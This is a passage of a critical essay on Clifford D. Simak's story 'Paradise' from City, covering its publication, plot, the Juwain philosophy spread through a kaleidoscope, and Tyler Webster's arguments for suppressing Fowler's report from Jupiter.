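# Clifford D. Simak's "Paradise": a better life on Jupiter and the attempt to keep it quiet

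## The story and its place in City

"Paradise" is a science fiction story by the American writer Clifford D. Simak. A man comes back from Jupiter, where a machine had given him the body of a native species, and reports that people who make the change live far better than anyone on Earth. The official who receives the report believes it but wants to keep it from the public, because he expects everybody would go. Simak published the story in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1946, and six years later he made it the fifth of the eight linked tales in his book *City*.

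Simak (1904–1988) was a newspaperman. He worked at the Minneapolis Tribune from 1939 to 1976, according to *24. City*, a page about the book on a website about its first publisher, Gnome Press. *City* follows one family, the Websters, and their robot servant Jenkins over several thousand years, as people abandon first their cities and then the Earth. Intelligent Dogs inherit the planet and tell the tales to their pups as legends. Dog commentators introduce each tale with mock-scholarly notes, and they are not at all sure that Man ever existed.

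### Publication

The first four tales came out between May and November 1944, and "Paradise" followed nineteen months later. Mark R. Kelly, reviewing the book in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, suspects that Simak thought for a while before deciding to go on. That is a guess, but it fits the way "Paradise" joins the two previous tales, which were unrelated, into one plot. "Census", the third tale, had left a stolen manuscript unaccounted for, and "Desertion", the fourth, had left a man and a dog on Jupiter with no intention of returning.

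Readers liked "Paradise", ranking it second of the five stories in the June 1946 issue. The ranking came from the magazine's regular poll, "The Analytical Laboratory", in which a lower score was better. The publisher, Street & Smith (1946), printed the results in September. "Paradise" scored 2.56, behind Theodore Sturgeon's "Chromium Helmet" at 2.39 and just ahead of Raymond F. Jones's "Forecast" at 2.60. The other two stories trailed by more than a point. The magazine did not give the number of votes.

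Simak wrote the preface and notes for the 1952 volume. According to *24. City*, they were meant to make separate stories pass for a single work, since novels sold better. Gnome Press printed 5,000 copies at $2.75 and called the book a new novel on the jacket. The copyright page credited only seven earlier stories and mistakenly left out "Desertion", the one on which "Paradise" most depends. *City* won the International Fantasy Award in 1953 over Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. Simak added a ninth tale, "Epilog", in 1973, and it first appeared in the book in the 1981 Ace paperback. The Tell Tale Books page *Paradise* lists English printings of the story in that paperback, a 2003 Science Fiction Book Club hardcover and a 2022 Open Road collection, *The Shipshape Miracle and Other Stories*.

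### What has already happened

The trouble starts in the second tale, "Huddling Place". Jerome Webster, a surgeon, lives on the family estate with robot servants and has little reason to leave, since he can send his image anywhere in the world. When Juwain, a Martian philosopher he once knew, urgently needs treatment, Jerome is asked to travel to Mars. He cannot make himself go because he has developed agoraphobia, which he comes to believe has become common among humans.

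Juwain dies just before completing a new philosophy. In "Census" (Astounding, September 1944), people believe the philosophy would have put humankind ahead "a hundred thousand years in two short generations". Jerome's descendants spend their lives trying to make up for the loss. His son Thomas, almost eighty-six, has designed the ship in which Thomas's son Allen is flying to Alpha Centauri, and sees it as a way "to wipe out that stigma of long ago". Another of Thomas's sons, Bruce, has surgically given dogs speech and hopes they will one day think alongside people as a second intelligent race.

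Richard Grant, a census taker for the World Committee, the government in Geneva, comes to this household. He counts people, but his main job is to find mutants. Many live in ordinary society, including most members of the Committee, but a conventional upbringing has blunted their gifts. Grant wants one who grew up outside that society, in the backwoods, where people no longer live under any government. He carries Juwain's unfinished manuscript, hoping that such a mutant could complete it.

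Grant finds Joe, who is 163 years old, calls himself "scarcely adolescent" and can hear Grant's thoughts. Joe has kept an anthill warm and fed through the winters so the ants don't have to start over each spring, and they have progressed to harnessed carts and tiny smokestacks. He did this for amusement and has not looked at them for almost fifteen years. Grant offers him money, then fame, then the gratitude of the human race, but Joe wants none of them. While Joe is reading, Grant finally realizes that the planners in Geneva had wrongly assumed that anyone clever enough to finish the work would care what other people thought of him. Joe lacks what Grant calls the need for "the approval of his fellow humans", which Grant believes holds society together but also causes mob violence and persecution.

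Joe identifies where Juwain went wrong, then folds up the manuscript and pockets it, remarking that he "can use this thing myself". He kicks the anthill to pieces, and when Grant raises a gun, Joe knocks him out. By this time Grant has realised that Joe also walked across the Websters' lawn twenty years earlier and showed Thomas the mistake in the design of his star drive, so the family's proudest achievement depended on a stranger's whim. In Astounding's text the mutants already have the traits that the plot of "Paradise" requires: they are telepathic, extremely long-lived and indifferent to everyone else.

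"Desertion" moves to Jupiter and leaves out the Websters and the manuscript. A human body cannot survive on the planet's surface, so the explorers use a converter, a machine that turns a person into a member of another species and can later turn them back. On Jupiter they become Lopers, the planet's native intelligent animals. Kent Fowler, who sends the men out from one of the domes, has seen five of them go through the converter and vanish. Rather than order a sixth to follow, he goes himself and takes his old dog, Towser.

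Outside, Fowler finds Jupiter nothing like the view from the dome. The ammonia storms have become beautiful, and he and Towser can hear each other's thoughts and understand things that neither could have grasped before. Fowler concludes that his brain had never worked properly on Earth and reflects, "Maybe we are the morons of the universe." The others had not died but had stayed because they could not bear to come back, and he and Towser now make the same choice. In the last lines, Towser objects that the men would turn him back into a dog, and Fowler adds, "And me … back into a man."

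Kelly, in Black Gate, doubts the science, comparing it to the discredited idea that people use only a tenth of their brains, and sees no reason to think the human mind is badly suited to its surroundings. That is a fair point about real brains, but in "Paradise" the superiority of Loper life is a settled fact. Even the man who most wants to suppress Fowler's report accepts that it is true.

### The plot of "Paradise"

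Five years later, Fowler and Towser stand outside the dome again. Fowler knows he should have come sooner, and that he stayed away because he was afraid of being a man again. Towser will not go in with him. As a dog he was old and flea-bitten, with bad teeth and nightmares in which rabbits chased him, and he would rather die than return to that. Fowler promises to come back for him.

Fowler is already worrying about how to explain himself. He can easily say that Lopers need neither food nor sleep, but no human language has words for much of the rest. To get in, he first has to show the operators who he is, because the converter rebuilds a person from a pattern, and the wrong pattern would turn him into one of the other missing men. He scratches his name in mirror writing on the wet lens of a television camera that watches the surface, and writes it again when the ammonia rain washes it away.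 The door opens, and he walks up the ramp while Towser's last thoughts fade behind him.

The scene changes to Geneva, centuries after "Census", where Tyler Webster, secretary of the World Committee, is holding a press conference. He has routine good news: a dispute on Venus is over, biological experiments on Pluto are making progress, and a new expedition to Centauri will leave shortly. The last expedition never arrived. Allen Webster, whose father had been so sure of him, vanished on the way, and a statue of him now stands in the garden of the family house. Tyler Webster also reminds the reporters that the last murder in the solar system happened 125 years ago to the day. When somebody asks after his son, he shows them a kaleidoscope he bought as a present that afternoon at the corner toyshop, an old-fashioned toy that a company has just started selling again. One of the reporters asks where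 he can get one for his own boy.

Stephen Andrews of Interplanetary News asks the question Webster has been dreading, whether a man converted on Jupiter has returned to Earth. Webster confirms it but refuses to say more. The journalists file out, some of them angry.

Almost at once, the dogs tell Tyler Webster that Joe has visited the old Webster house and that Jenkins let him in. Bruce Webster had meant the dogs to be humankind's partners, but for the past century they have served mainly as police because they can sense a mutant wherever he hides. John Culver, the head of world security, suspects that the surveillance has finally worn the mutants down. Tyler Webster wants to believe this but can't.

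Webster goes out to the garden, where Fowler has been waiting while officials examine his claims. A terrier there has been acting like an ordinary dog, digging for an imaginary rabbit, and Fowler, who knows it is an act, has been calling him Rover. The dog, whose name is Elmer, tells Webster that the visitor is human, though not completely, and is not a mutant. Webster tells Fowler that he believes the report and that it terrifies him. They quarrel over what people would do if they heard it and who has the right to decide whether they should. Fowler, who suffers every hour that he spends in a human body, loses his temper and shouts that one Webster lost the world Juwain's philosophy and another ruined its chance of working with the mutants. The first charge is fair, but no scene supports the second in the earlier tales, where Grant is the man who fails to win Joe over. Fowler storms off to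 tell the press and the radio. Webster swears to fight him, but when Elmer offers to bring Fowler down, Webster tells him to let Fowler go.

Then Jenkins comes on the screen, puzzled, and hands over to Joe. Joe has the first grey hairs at his temples and is as amused as ever. When Webster accuses him of stealing the manuscript from Grant, Joe replies that it was useless and he only took it away to correct it. He describes the finished philosophy, hints that Webster might like to bargain for it, cheerfully admits there is a catch and ends the call. Webster sits into the evening, trying to decide whether the offer was honest, a joke or a trap.

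Webster's secretary tells him that Fowler has come back. While he waits, Webster picks up the kaleidoscope, looks into it and turns it. The colours seem to seize his brain. He drops the tube, holds on to the desk until the pain passes, and wonders whether something is wrong with his heart. He has just received the Juwain philosophy, which the mutants have hidden in the patterns.

Fowler has returned to apologise. He still intends to speak out, but he would like them to part with a handshake. As he tries to describe what he had hoped to bring home from Jupiter, Webster understands far more than the words convey, as though the disappointment were his own. Webster asks whether Fowler has kept some Loper ability that would account for it. Fowler has kept only a few blurred memories and a longing to be back. Webster looks at the toy on his desk but does not mention it. He asks Fowler to wait a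 day or two. Fowler agrees, warning that he will not change his mind, and they shake hands.

From the window Webster sees a new advertising sign throwing shifting coloured figures across the night sky. Thousands of people must be looking at it. He realizes what Joe has done, and what will follow once people who can understand Fowler hear him speak.

Webster keeps an old gun in his desk drawer, a museum piece he had never thought of using. If Fowler died and the stations on Jupiter closed, the discovery might stay secret. He cleans the gun with a handkerchief, tries the mechanism, and for a few minutes intends to kill Fowler. But it would be the first murder in 125 years, and he can imagine too well how people would find reasons for others afterwards. He puts the gun back and walks to the door. Fowler may already have looked at the sign, but if he has not, there is still the kaleidoscope,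 and the two of them can talk again.

The story stops there, before anyone has left for Jupiter and before Fowler has told the public anything. Summaries are often unclear about this. Kelly's summary in Black Gate describes Fowler's account spreading once he reaches Earth, but when the tale ends the press knows only that a man has come back. Webster foresees the mass departure, but it happens between this tale and the next, "Hobbies", by which time almost everyone has left Earth.

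## The Juwain philosophy and how Joe spreads it

In *Ciudad*, the Spanish translation of Simak's *City*, Joe begins his account of the Juwain philosophy by telling Tyler Webster that human beings live alone. He says people never know one another because they have no common ground on which to do it. They make friends out of emotion, without real understanding. They work towards similar ends because they put up with each other, and when they settle a problem by agreement, the stronger have overruled the weaker. When Webster asks what anybody loses by this, Joe answers that they lose everything.

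The finished philosophy would let one person take another's point of view. A listener would know what a speaker was talking about and how he felt, and would accept that the speaker's idea had some validity, because he would grasp the thought behind the words. Although everyone calls it a philosophy, it doesn't require anyone to follow an argument or adopt a doctrine. Juwain left a manuscript, and Joe found a mistake in it by reading it. Simak never explains how that manuscript became an ability the mutants could hand out.

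Webster first guesses that the philosophy is telepathy, but Joe says it is not quite that. The mutants are already telepaths, and Webster believes they can learn almost anything by probing other minds. The story shows the philosophy working only when somebody speaks. Joe thinks it may be almost better than telepathy, but the mutants have had little use for it. Webster reasons that telepathy serves their purposes, and that people who don't care about each other don't need to understand each other.

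It also differs from sympathy. In the garden, when Fowler says that every hour he spends as a human is torture, Webster says he is sorry, without sharing Fowler's feeling, and then explains the tests. That evening, Webster feels Fowler's disappointment almost as though he were Fowler.

Webster hopes at first that people who understand each other will agree. He imagines an end to quarrels, prejudice and misrepresentation, with people adopting one another's ideas and considering problems from every angle, in engineering as much as in psychology. Within hours he gains the ability to understand others this way, but his own conduct suggests that understanding does not always lead to agreement. He understands Fowler, still thinks somebody must stop him, and soon takes a gun out of a drawer.

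In the Dogs' note to this tale, the commentator finds it a serious weakness that humans could not appreciate each other's ideas, an obstacle that no amount of machinery would remove. He thinks they knew this, or they would not have been so anxious to get Juwain's philosophy, but that they wanted it for power and glory rather than wisdom. In his view, they were racing some invisible competitor, and nothing in the legend suggests what they meant to do if they won. This is only partly fair to Webster. When Joe mentions the philosophy, Webster soon turns to the old promise of a hundred thousand years' progress in two generations and wonders whether it was an exaggeration. But he also wants people to stop misunderstanding one another, which the commentator leaves out. The commentator has a reason to sharpen the contrast between Dogs and humans, because he takes the tale as support for a theory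 that Dogs invented Man as their own opposite.

### "Semantics" and General Semantics

After suggesting telepathy, Webster tries "semantics", the study of meaning. Joe says he can call it that if he likes, but adds that the philosophy covers what a speaker implies as well as what his words mean in themselves.

Science fiction readers in 1946 would have associated the word with General Semantics, a movement founded in Chicago in 1938 by Alfred Korzybski, a Polish count who had settled in America and published *Science and Sanity* in 1933. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *General Semantics*, he taught that people became mentally unsound by clinging to two-valued, either-or logic, which he thought was built into the structure of Indo-European languages. He believed new habits of thought would correct this, and his more naive followers may have expected to become supermen. *Astounding* serialised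 A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā*, a novel with such a superman as its hero, from August to October 1945, and published "Paradise" eight months after the last instalment. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, took a persuasive interest in the movement, and an article in Gizmodo suggests that Korzybski's most powerful effect may have been on the science fiction of Campbell's era. Fans also took up the ideas, but dropped them just as quickly because their promoters had "terribly oversold" them, according to Fancyclopedia 3's *Alfred Korzybski*.

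Simak had probably heard of General Semantics, then, but there is little evidence that he was thinking of it. The SF Encyclopedia gives van Vogt and H. Beam Piper as examples of writers the movement influenced. Lee Konstantinou, quoted on the blog Isegoria, adds Robert A. Heinlein, L. Ron Hubbard, Reginald Bretnor and Frank Herbert. Neither mentions Simak. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate, raises the possibility that Simak had General Semantics in mind but says he doesn't know enough about the movement to judge. Simak's biography doesn't help much either. Sharp (2023) admits in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak* that we don't know what Simak read or what influenced his view of the world.

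The ideas are not a close match. Korzybski wanted people to train themselves to notice how they abstracted from a reality that was not made of language, and to pause before reacting to anything new. A person could practise that alone, whereas the Juwain philosophy is about what passes between two people and is acquired in seconds, without practice. Simak had also introduced Juwain's unfinished work into the series in July 1944, more than a year before van Vogt's serial, although Joe's definition did not appear until 1946. The link is conjecture, and Simak may simply have given Webster a fashionable word to say.

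### The toy and the sign

The mutants deliver the philosophy visually, through a kaleidoscope. When Webster turns it, he feels the philosophy arrive as a pain in his head, and he is horrified that he was about to give the kaleidoscope to a child.

Webster works out an explanation only later, at the window. He guesses that the patterns shock certain centres of the brain and wake a part that humans have not yet used. He thinks evolution would eventually have brought this part into use, and the mutants have started it early. Joe never confirms any of this. If Webster is right, the mutants have activated something already in the human brain rather than introduced a foreign idea.

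The toyshop received its stock that same day. Webster expects that by the next morning men, women and children will have looked into a kaleidoscope, or at something else that he cannot guess. Even people who buy no toys will see the sign in the sky if they glance up. The toy was already on Webster's desk that afternoon when John Culver, the head of security, assured him that the mutants had done nothing in a hundred years without Culver's office knowing.

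Fowler wrote in his report that he could not tell everything, because for some things there were no words. Webster had been relying on this. He reckons that in ordinary language the news from Jupiter would have been vague, and that people might have believed it for a while but would then have begun to doubt it and listened to other arguments. Fowler still has no better words, but the Juwain philosophy lets his audience understand what he means without them, so Webster has lost his one advantage.

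That audience can reach only Fowler's mind, however, and Fowler has come back as a man with a few dim memories and a longing. Webster expects people to know what Jupiter is like as clearly as Fowler does, but Fowler no longer knows it as clearly as he did when he was a Loper. His listeners may feel his full certainty and homesickness and get only a faint impression of what caused them. The story treats his report as true, so they will not be misled about the main point. Still, nothing in Joe's description suggests that the philosophy would protect anyone from a speaker who was sincere but mistaken.

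### Fowler's second visit

Simak shows the philosophy being tested only once, at the meeting that evening, and he gives it to only one of the two men. Fowler leans over the desk and says it was as if he had come to tell people that paradise lay just across the street. He asks whether Webster understands, at least a little. Webster's hands are shaking so much that he has to press them together in his lap, and he can barely answer.

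After Fowler denies bringing any Loper power home, Webster checks his result by rephrasing the question. He asks whether Fowler can make him feel what Fowler felt, and Fowler says he can't, so the change must be in Webster. Webster pushes the kaleidoscope with a finger, and it rolls across the desk.

A moment later Fowler and Webster have an ordinary human misunderstanding. Fowler says that his message is like a religion to him and that he has to show people the road. Webster calls him a messiah, and Fowler stiffens because he thinks he is being laughed at. Webster, who knows exactly how Fowler feels, tells him almost gently that he wasn't mocking him. Fowler had only the word and the tone to go by and misread both, which illustrates what Joe meant by people living alone.

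Webster could put this right at once by handing over the toy. He picks it up, rubs it with his palm and decides to wait, wondering whether he wants Fowler to understand him as well as he understands Fowler. Simak doesn't explain the hesitation, but a likely reason is that Webster can now use what he knows of Fowler, and Fowler can't do the same to him. If Fowler looked into the tube, he would discover how much of Webster's argument is fear, and he might also realise how well a crowd would understand him. But he would also feel for the first time what the human race means to Webster, which Webster hasn't managed to convey in any speech. Webster makes another speech instead, and it wins him a delay of a day or two. He comes round to sharing the toy only later that evening, while he still has the gun out.

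### What Joe wants

After the call, Webster's guesses about Joe's motives range from an honest offer to a gift meant to do harm. He gives up because he thinks nobody can understand a mutant's reasons.

Joe presents it as kindness, saying the mutants have been thinking all this time about how they might help. Webster asks why they kept the philosophy to themselves, when by offering it they could have won acceptance and had the dogs called off. Joe finds this funny, because the mutants have never cared whether anyone accepted them. He says the price would be high but perhaps worth paying, and that there are a couple of catches, which they can discuss once Webster has found them. He never names the price or the catches. He was only pretending to negotiate, because he had already delivered the philosophy, and it lay within Webster's reach throughout the conversation.

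The timing is even stronger evidence against kindness as Joe's motive. The mutants have had the philosophy for centuries, yet it reaches the shops while Fowler is in Geneva waiting to speak. Webster assumes that they learned about Fowler by telepathy. He also suspects that Joe can see an hour or two into the future, since Joe seems to have known that Webster would pick up the toy. Webster concludes that Joe had been waiting until the philosophy would work as a weapon. It would send people to Jupiter, leaving the mutants the rest of the solar system in which to build whatever culture they liked.

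Popular summaries of *City* sometimes attribute the episode to mischief. Mischief explains the call very well, because a weapon works best unannounced, yet Joe phoned the man in Geneva most likely to object. Webster thinks the call was meant to let him know what had happened when he could no longer do anything about it. Mischief does not explain why the mutants waited so long and then acted that week. Kelly's summary in Black Gate notes that humans need the philosophy and the mutants do not, but it leaves out the toy and so does not address the question of motive.

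Webster's theory about the solar system also has weaknesses. He is furious and frightened when he makes this guess, and "Hobbies" does not support it. In that story, the mutants are still on Earth long after the departure, keeping to their houses and doing nobody knows what. They may have wanted something smaller. Joe complains on the call that he and his friends can't turn round without tripping over a dog, and if humankind moved to Jupiter, the people who set the dogs on them would be gone. On either reading, the mutants benefit from the move, and Joe can also enjoy the joke.

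### Knowledge without consent

Thanks to Joe, the people who later choose Jupiter will be better informed. Without him, they would have had to judge a garbled account of something real. The patterns don't make anyone want to go. Webster has looked at them and feels everything that Fowler feels, but he opposes Fowler as firmly as before. Webster never thinks of using the philosophy to make his own case, but if he spoke to the public, his listeners could feel his attachment to humankind as keenly as Fowler's attachment to Jupiter.

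Still, the mutants alter people's brains without asking or telling them. The process hurts, it reaches children through a toy, and Simak gives no hint that anyone can reverse it. Joe could reply that people would have agreed to it. He reminds Webster that the whole solar system once waited for news of the philosophy, and most people would probably have been glad to have it. But they would have been agreeing to understand their neighbours, and nobody asked whether they wanted to gain that ability just in time for one man's message, at a moment chosen by mutants who want them to act on it.

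The manipulation lies mainly in that timing. If Joe had handed over the corrected work a century earlier, people would have had time to get used to it and to learn that another person's longing can feel like their own and still be a poor guide to what they should do. Instead, many of them will hear Fowler only a day or two after gaining the ability. Webster could hardly speak when he first experienced it. Fowler's report is true, but people will be weighing it with minds that someone else has just changed for that purpose. This makes it even harder to say whether a changed mind can judge its former life.

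Webster is in no position to object on principle. He is enraged with Joe, but he likes how Joe has changed people's minds. Holding the gun, he reflects that if Fowler were dead and the stations closed, humankind would keep the philosophy and advance faster than ever. He objects to how the mutants are using it. When he sets off to find Fowler, he plans to use the kaleidoscope if the sign has not already worked. Simak doesn't say whether Webster will tell Fowler what the kaleidoscope does before handing it over.

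## Webster's case for silence and Fowler's case for telling

By the time the kaleidoscopes reach the toyshop, Webster is already keeping Fowler's news from the public, though by fairly mild means. At the press conference he confirms that a man has returned but refuses to comment. He can see from the reporters' faces that some have guessed part of the truth from his refusal and that others will write furiously about the public's right to be informed. Once they have gone, he imagines people crucifying him for his silence. So he can't believe that the public has quietly agreed to leave such matters to him.

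Fowler has given the World Committee a written report, and Webster has asked him to stay in Geneva while officials check it. The closest thing to a trick is Elmer pretending to be an ordinary dog, and Fowler isn't fooled. Webster tells Fowler that he has always been free to leave. When Fowler asks whether he may return to Jupiter, Webster says that, as things stand, it would be a good idea. Fowler answers bitterly that he is surprised Webster didn't suggest it himself, since the officials could then file the report and forget it. When Fowler storms off to tell the world, Webster stops Elmer from chasing him, saying that Fowler has as much right to do what he wants as Webster does. That evening Webster asks Fowler to wait a day or two, a small request given that Fowler had kept the same news to himself on Jupiter for five years.

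Webster doesn't lie about Fowler or lock him up, but this kind of silence can't last. The press knows that somebody has returned, and the operators in the dome watched a Loper write Fowler's name. Jupiter has dozens of conversion stations, and another man might walk into any of them. Fowler also points out that the authorities had assumed the missing men were dead and kept sending others after them. If Webster suppresses the report, everyone else will go on thinking those men are dead, including their families, whom Simak never mentions.

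### The argument in the garden

Webster gives his reasons piecemeal, with Fowler interrupting. Put in order, they are:

1. Life as a Loper is better than life as a human being.
2. If people hear this and believe it, nearly all of them will go to Jupiter.
3. The human race will then come to an end.
4. The race has a heritage and a future that matter more than the happiness of the people now alive.
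5. People who decide for themselves will think of their own happiness and forget the race.
6. The World Committee may therefore keep the news from them.

Fowler objects that Webster can't know what he is talking about, because he has never been a Loper. This seems to miss Webster's point, since he replies at once that he is ready to admit Loper life is better. But Webster also says that humans will go further than Lopers in the long run, and the objection is a good one against that claim. Webster has one man's account of how it feels to be a Loper and no idea what millions of them might achieve together. In the evening he is more careful, and says only that he hates to see people exchange their destiny for one that nobody can be sure of. That would be a reason for sending a few people first or going slowly, but it is a poor reason for hiding the choice, especially as he can't be sure where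 the human race is heading either.

Webster and Fowler are both sure that nearly everyone would go. Webster thinks the Lopers' lifespan of thousands of years would be enough to persuade them, and Fowler nervously says he had expected as much. Experience supports them, since nobody who left the converters came back until Fowler did, and he longs to return. But those men had felt what it was like before they decided to stay, whereas people on Earth would have only a description. Webster later reckons that Fowler's description would not have convinced them for long without the Juwain philosophy. If he is right, he could have published the report that afternoon, argued against it openly and kept a good many people on Earth.

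The third step needs a qualification, because Fowler's return shows that the converter also works in reverse. The human race would end because people didn't want to come back, even though they could. Even if that would be a terrible loss, Webster still has to show that it entitles him to say nothing.

Webster makes his best speech about the human race at the second meeting. He says humans began as animals a million years ago and slowly developed their customs, technology and philosophy. Their progress has been geometric, and now that they are on the right road for the first time, he expects them to soon advance further than in all their past. He has some evidence: the dispute on Venus ended once the two sides agreed to talk, engineers have just perfected Thomas Webster's star drive, and nobody has committed a murder for 125 years. Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, another review of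 the book, also describes a humanity that has reached lasting peace and cultural growth. Fowler is impressed enough to wait a little. But Webster could have made the same case to the public on the radio, so it doesn't justify keeping Fowler quiet.

Webster doesn't consult the public because he has no faith in it. He tells Fowler that people would react like a herd and give selfish answers. Yet he admires these people's progress, and they have given up killing and learned to settle their quarrels by talking. If they are on the verge of greatness, they ought to be able to hear the truth about Jupiter. He is also inconsistent about the herd instinct. Earlier that afternoon he had reflected that it had held the human race together, and that the mutants stood apart because they lacked it. In the garden he gives it as a reason for not consulting anyone.

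Webster could have made a better argument without calling anybody selfish. Suppose a woman wants the human race to continue but also wants to become a Loper. She can't save the race by staying if almost everyone else leaves, and she does it no harm by leaving if almost everyone else stays. Either way she has a reason to go. So does everybody who feels as she does, and together they may end the human race, which none of them wanted. This is a real danger, but secrecy is an odd remedy for it. People in that position need to decide together, perhaps by voting on how many may leave each year, and they can't do that without knowing about life as a Loper.

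Fowler's position is also unclear here. He nods when Webster suggests that Fowler wants the people to have their say, but that could mean a binding vote or letting each person choose. A majority might vote to close the stations, and Fowler, who feels he must show everyone the road, never says whether he would accept that.

Fowler's other argument is that the authorities spent billions of dollars and lost hundreds of lives to find out what Jupiter was like, and now that he has brought the answer, they tell him he is right but should not have come. The expense doesn't prove that anybody should publish, since the money is gone either way. But the authorities were presumably asking on the public's behalf, so they can hardly keep the answer to themselves because they dislike it. Fowler has also behaved well towards them. He could have left them no choice by going to the newspapers first, but he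 came to the World Committee instead.

Simak shows no meeting of that Committee. Webster discusses the mutants with John Culver, but he discusses Fowler's report only with Fowler, so in practice he alone is deciding for everybody. He is also not impartial, because much of what he calls human destiny is the history of his family. Shortly before going out to the garden, he had proudly reviewed his ancestors' achievements, from the star drive to the talking dogs, and finished with his own appointment. After the quarrel, he decides instead that the Websters are a jinx on humankind.

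Neither man mentions the dogs, although a dog is sitting beside Webster's chair. Bruce Webster meant them to be humankind's partners, and if the humans leave, the dogs will be on their own. A duty to the dogs, who already exist, might have helped Webster's case more than anything he says about destiny. But it still wouldn't justify keeping the choice from people, because they could be told about it before they chose.

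### Jupiter for the old

Fowler asks whether he is right but can do nothing about it, and Webster proposes a compromise. Jupiter might become a kind of old people's home for those who have lived useful lives. He says this would save the human race without losing Jupiter. Fowler snorts that this is like putting an old horse out to grass, with paradise as a special favour.

The plan is better than he allows. If a Loper lives for three thousand years, someone who remained human until seventy would spend little more than two per cent of his life waiting. Old age seems no obstacle, since Towser went into the converter worn out and came out full of energy. Meanwhile people would carry on the work Webster values and have children, so the race would continue.

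But Fowler has seen what is wrong with it. Somebody would have to judge which lives had been useful, and the government would gain enormous power over anyone who hoped to qualify. People who died young would never live as Lopers. A thirty-year-old with a painful disease would have to endure it for decades, even though a cure existed, for the sake of a race that might do perfectly well without his help. If Loper life is as good as both men believe, the authorities would be withholding an immense benefit until late in life and granting it only as a reward for service.

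The proposal also weakens Webster's case for silence. People could not look forward to retiring on Jupiter unless they knew about it, so he must think it possible to tell them the truth and still make most of them wait. He has some grounds for this, because he expects people to ask the government to send them, which suggests that the government controls the way there. He seems to fear that it could not keep refusing them. That fear is reasonable, but it is about how firmly officials can hold to an unpopular rule, and they could at least defend the rule in public. Fowler is too angry to bargain. He might have accepted the principle of telling everyone and then argued about the retirement age. Neither of them mentions the plan again, even in the evening, when both are calmer.

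### Official secrecy in 1946

Readers of the June 1946 *Astounding* had reason to think about governments that kept knowledge to themselves. PaperBackSwap's *Astounding Science Fiction June 1946* lists an article in the issue called "Secrecy and Death", by the editor, John W. Campbell. "Paradise" appeared in the same issue, so Simak can't have been replying to the article in print.

The quarrel over atomic secrets was public. The War Department was backing the May-Johnson bill to control nuclear energy, and according to Time, scientists disliked the bill's emphasis on secrecy. They thought it treated the atom mainly as a weapon, when it was also a new field of knowledge to explore for everyone's benefit. *The Triumph of Prophecy* (Berger, 1976) describes how *Astounding*'s writers took up the subject. Theodore Sturgeon attacked the military security system in "Memorial" (April 1946). In Chandler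 Davis's "Nightmare" (May 1946), spies smuggle parts of atomic bombs into New York and escape, because even revealing their existence would force the United States into a war.

Much like Webster, Davis's officials keep quiet because they dread what would follow if the truth came out. But the officials are trying to prevent a war, and a government that hides the design of a bomb is trying to stop people from killing one another. Nobody in "Paradise" could use Fowler's report to hurt his neighbour. Webster fears only that people will hear it and do what is best for themselves, so the usual defence of official secrets does little to justify his silence.

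Berger also finds a general contempt for politicians in these stories, often together with a readiness to let an elite rule. Simak had shown some of this himself in "Lobby" (*Astounding*, April 1944), which contains a prediction that within a century vote-grabbers will have given way to men who train for government as doctors train for medicine. Tyler Webster could be one of these men. Simak presents him as conscientious and well informed, and tells most of "Paradise" from his point of view. Webster does not trust the public with the truth.

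Berger's complaint about another of Davis's stories, "To Still the Drums" (October 1946), also applies to Fowler. In the story, a young pilot flies to Washington with proof of a military plot, and Davis seems to assume that exposing the plot will be enough to defeat it. Berger remarks that in reality exposure is far more often the beginning of a crisis than the end. Fowler intends to tell everyone his news but has no plan for what happens afterward, when millions of people may want to leave at once and somebody will have to decide who goes first and who looks after those who stay.

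### The gun

When Webster sees the sign in the sky, he first thinks that people should have killed all the mutants, the way they would wipe out a dangerous disease, and he is surprised at how calmly he thinks it. Then he takes out the gun and thinks about Fowler. He believes that with Fowler dead and the stations closed, the mutants would be beaten, and the Centauri expedition and the experiments on Pluto would go ahead. The race would be driven forward by the understanding that the Juwain philosophy gives and by the renunciation of violence. Then he looks at the gun and realises that in deciding to kill Fowler, he has already decided to destroy that renunciation.

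Webster imagines what people would say if he killed a man. They would say that if Webster could kill, so could they, that some men needed killing and he deserved a medal for it, and that they might as well begin with the mutants. He has good reason to expect this, because a few minutes earlier he had wanted to kill the mutants himself. The Dogs' commentator scorns a species that took a million years to give up murder and then thought it a great feat. Webster is proud of that feat, but he has just found out how easily he could undo it.

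Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs* rightly says that Webster can think of no way to stop Fowler except killing him. This is a remarkable failure of imagination in a head of government. He never considers arresting Fowler, or closing the stations first and facing the public's anger. The murder would probably not keep the secret, either. The reporters already know that a man has returned, and if the secretary of the World Committee shot him, they would want to know what he had been about to say. Webster might avoid setting a precedent if nobody found out, but his secretary has just shown Fowler in, and Webster gives no thought to hiding the crime.

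Webster's reasoning in the garden implies that he should shoot Fowler. If the future of the race outweighs the happiness of everyone now living, it should also outweigh one man's life. A murder would damage the race, perhaps badly, but he expects the departure to end it. He can escape this conclusion only by treating peace as part of what he wants to save. A race that survived through murder would have lost its finest achievement, and would no longer be the thing he set out to defend. This is close to what he thinks, and it is consistent. But if the race is worth saving because of how its members treat each other, he also does it some harm by keeping them ignorant of a decision that concerns them all.

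In all these calculations Webster never considers that Fowler has a right to live. Not long before, he had felt Fowler's misery almost as his own, but now he thinks only about the effect on other people. He came closer to a principle in the garden, when he told the dog Elmer that Fowler had as much right as he had to do what he wanted. If he meant it, the principle protects Fowler when he speaks, and it is hard to see why it should not also protect the people who listen and decide to go. Webster never says this to Fowler, but it weakens his case more than anything Fowler says in reply.

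When Webster puts the gun back and goes to the door, he gives up force and accepts that Fowler will be able to understand him, which he had avoided minutes earlier by keeping the kaleidoscope to himself. He has not agreed to publish anything, and he may still hope that Fowler will choose to keep quiet once he feels what the race means to Webster. But the secret now depends on Fowler's consent. If Fowler still wants to speak after they have talked, Webster is unwilling to do what it would take to stop him.

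## Whether people may choose to stop being human

If Fowler speaks, everyone who believes him will have to decide whether to go. Webster thinks of this as something the human race would do, but each person who walks into the converter will be deciding about their own life.

### Fowler as a judge of both lives

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer, provided they aren't choosing it out of duty. He applied the same test to whole ways of living. He thought few human beings would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. If a pig is content to be a pig, he argued, that is because it knows only a pig's life.

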